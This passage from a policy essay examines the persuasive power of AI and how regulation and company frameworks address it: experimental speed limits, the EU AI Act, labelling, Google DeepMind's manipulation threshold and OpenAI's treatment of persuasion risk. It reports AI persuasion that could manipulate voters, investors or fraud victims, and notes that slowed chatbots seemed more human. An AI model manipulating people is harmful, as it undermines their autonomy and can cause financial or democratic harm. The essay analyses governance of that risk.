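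Limits on length and speed have stronger but indirect experimental support. Holding the AI to the debaters' message length and pace cut its persuasive effect by roughly 30%, which still left it level with the coached elite debaters. No study has tested such a limit as a policy, where persuaders could get around it by splitting a long message into several short ones, returning the next day or holding thousands of slow conversations at once.

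A general limit would also make chatbots much less useful. Someone who asks for an explanation of a diagnosis wants a full answer and doesn't want to wait a minute and a half for it. A limit might be tolerable if it applied only to campaign chatbots that contact voters first. Even then, voters might be more likely to mistake the AI for a person, because people rated the slowed AI as more human than the unrestricted one. Any speed limit should therefore come with a requirement to disclose that the persuader is an AI.

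### What the law and company policies cover

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI. Akbulut and colleagues explain that it prohibits "subliminal techniques" or the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only when this causes, or is likely to cause, "significant harm". Stealing someone's savings should meet that test, but steering a reader towards a sponsored novel almost certainly would not, and nor would most of the effects in the experiments. Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society, which this test may miss.

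The Act also requires organisations that deploy AI-generated content to label it, according to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*. Two American bills from 2023 would have imposed similar duties but did not pass. Labels are worth having for honesty's sake, but Gallegos and colleagues' results suggest that legislators shouldn't count on them to make written arguments less persuasive.

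Google DeepMind treats manipulation as a potentially severe risk in its own right, and added a threshold for it to its safety rules in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) covers models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, where this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Before releasing such a model, the company would have to document why the risk is acceptable, in what is called a safety case, and get internal approval.

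The company calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderately strong protection against theft of such models, because it expects manipulation to do damage slowly enough for society to respond. The investing results arguably meet the part of the threshold about changing beliefs, but they don't show harm on a severe scale, and no ethical experiment could show that. Deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold will therefore take much judgement.

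The threshold could also be weakened by a provision under which Google DeepMind, when assessing a release, may consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have fewer safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. That argument is easy to make about persuasion, because several companies already offer highly persuasive models. If they all relied on it, each could justify its release by pointing to the others.

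OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk, alongside cybersecurity, biological and other such weapons, and models acting autonomously. It dropped the category in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), arguing that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and needed society-wide solutions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called that argument "entirely unpersuasive". Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be no longer treating persuasion as a core risk.

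OpenAI has since returned to the subject in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks, probably because of legal requirements, and gives election interference as an example. It sets out three levels of risk for each of the other categories but none for manipulation. It describes OpenAI's approach as exploratory and says monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

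Monitoring a model after release has some value because a test before release can easily mislead. Akbulut and colleagues found that results from one subject or country were a poor guide to another, and that counting manipulative tactics didn't reliably predict success. But monitoring reveals a problem only after people have been exposed to it, and the developer can't monitor a model that someone runs on their own computer. Google DeepMind's experiments also show that testing before release is feasible, so a company could do both.

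OpenAI's definition of severe harm is also an awkward fit for manipulation. It includes risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, from a single incident. A fraud that took $10,000 from each of 5,000 people would total $50 million, a twentieth of the financial threshold, even if all the thefts counted as one incident. The definition allows for other kinds of severe harm, but a threshold designed for disasters is a poor way to detect many small losses, which cheap one-to-one persuasion seems most likely to cause.
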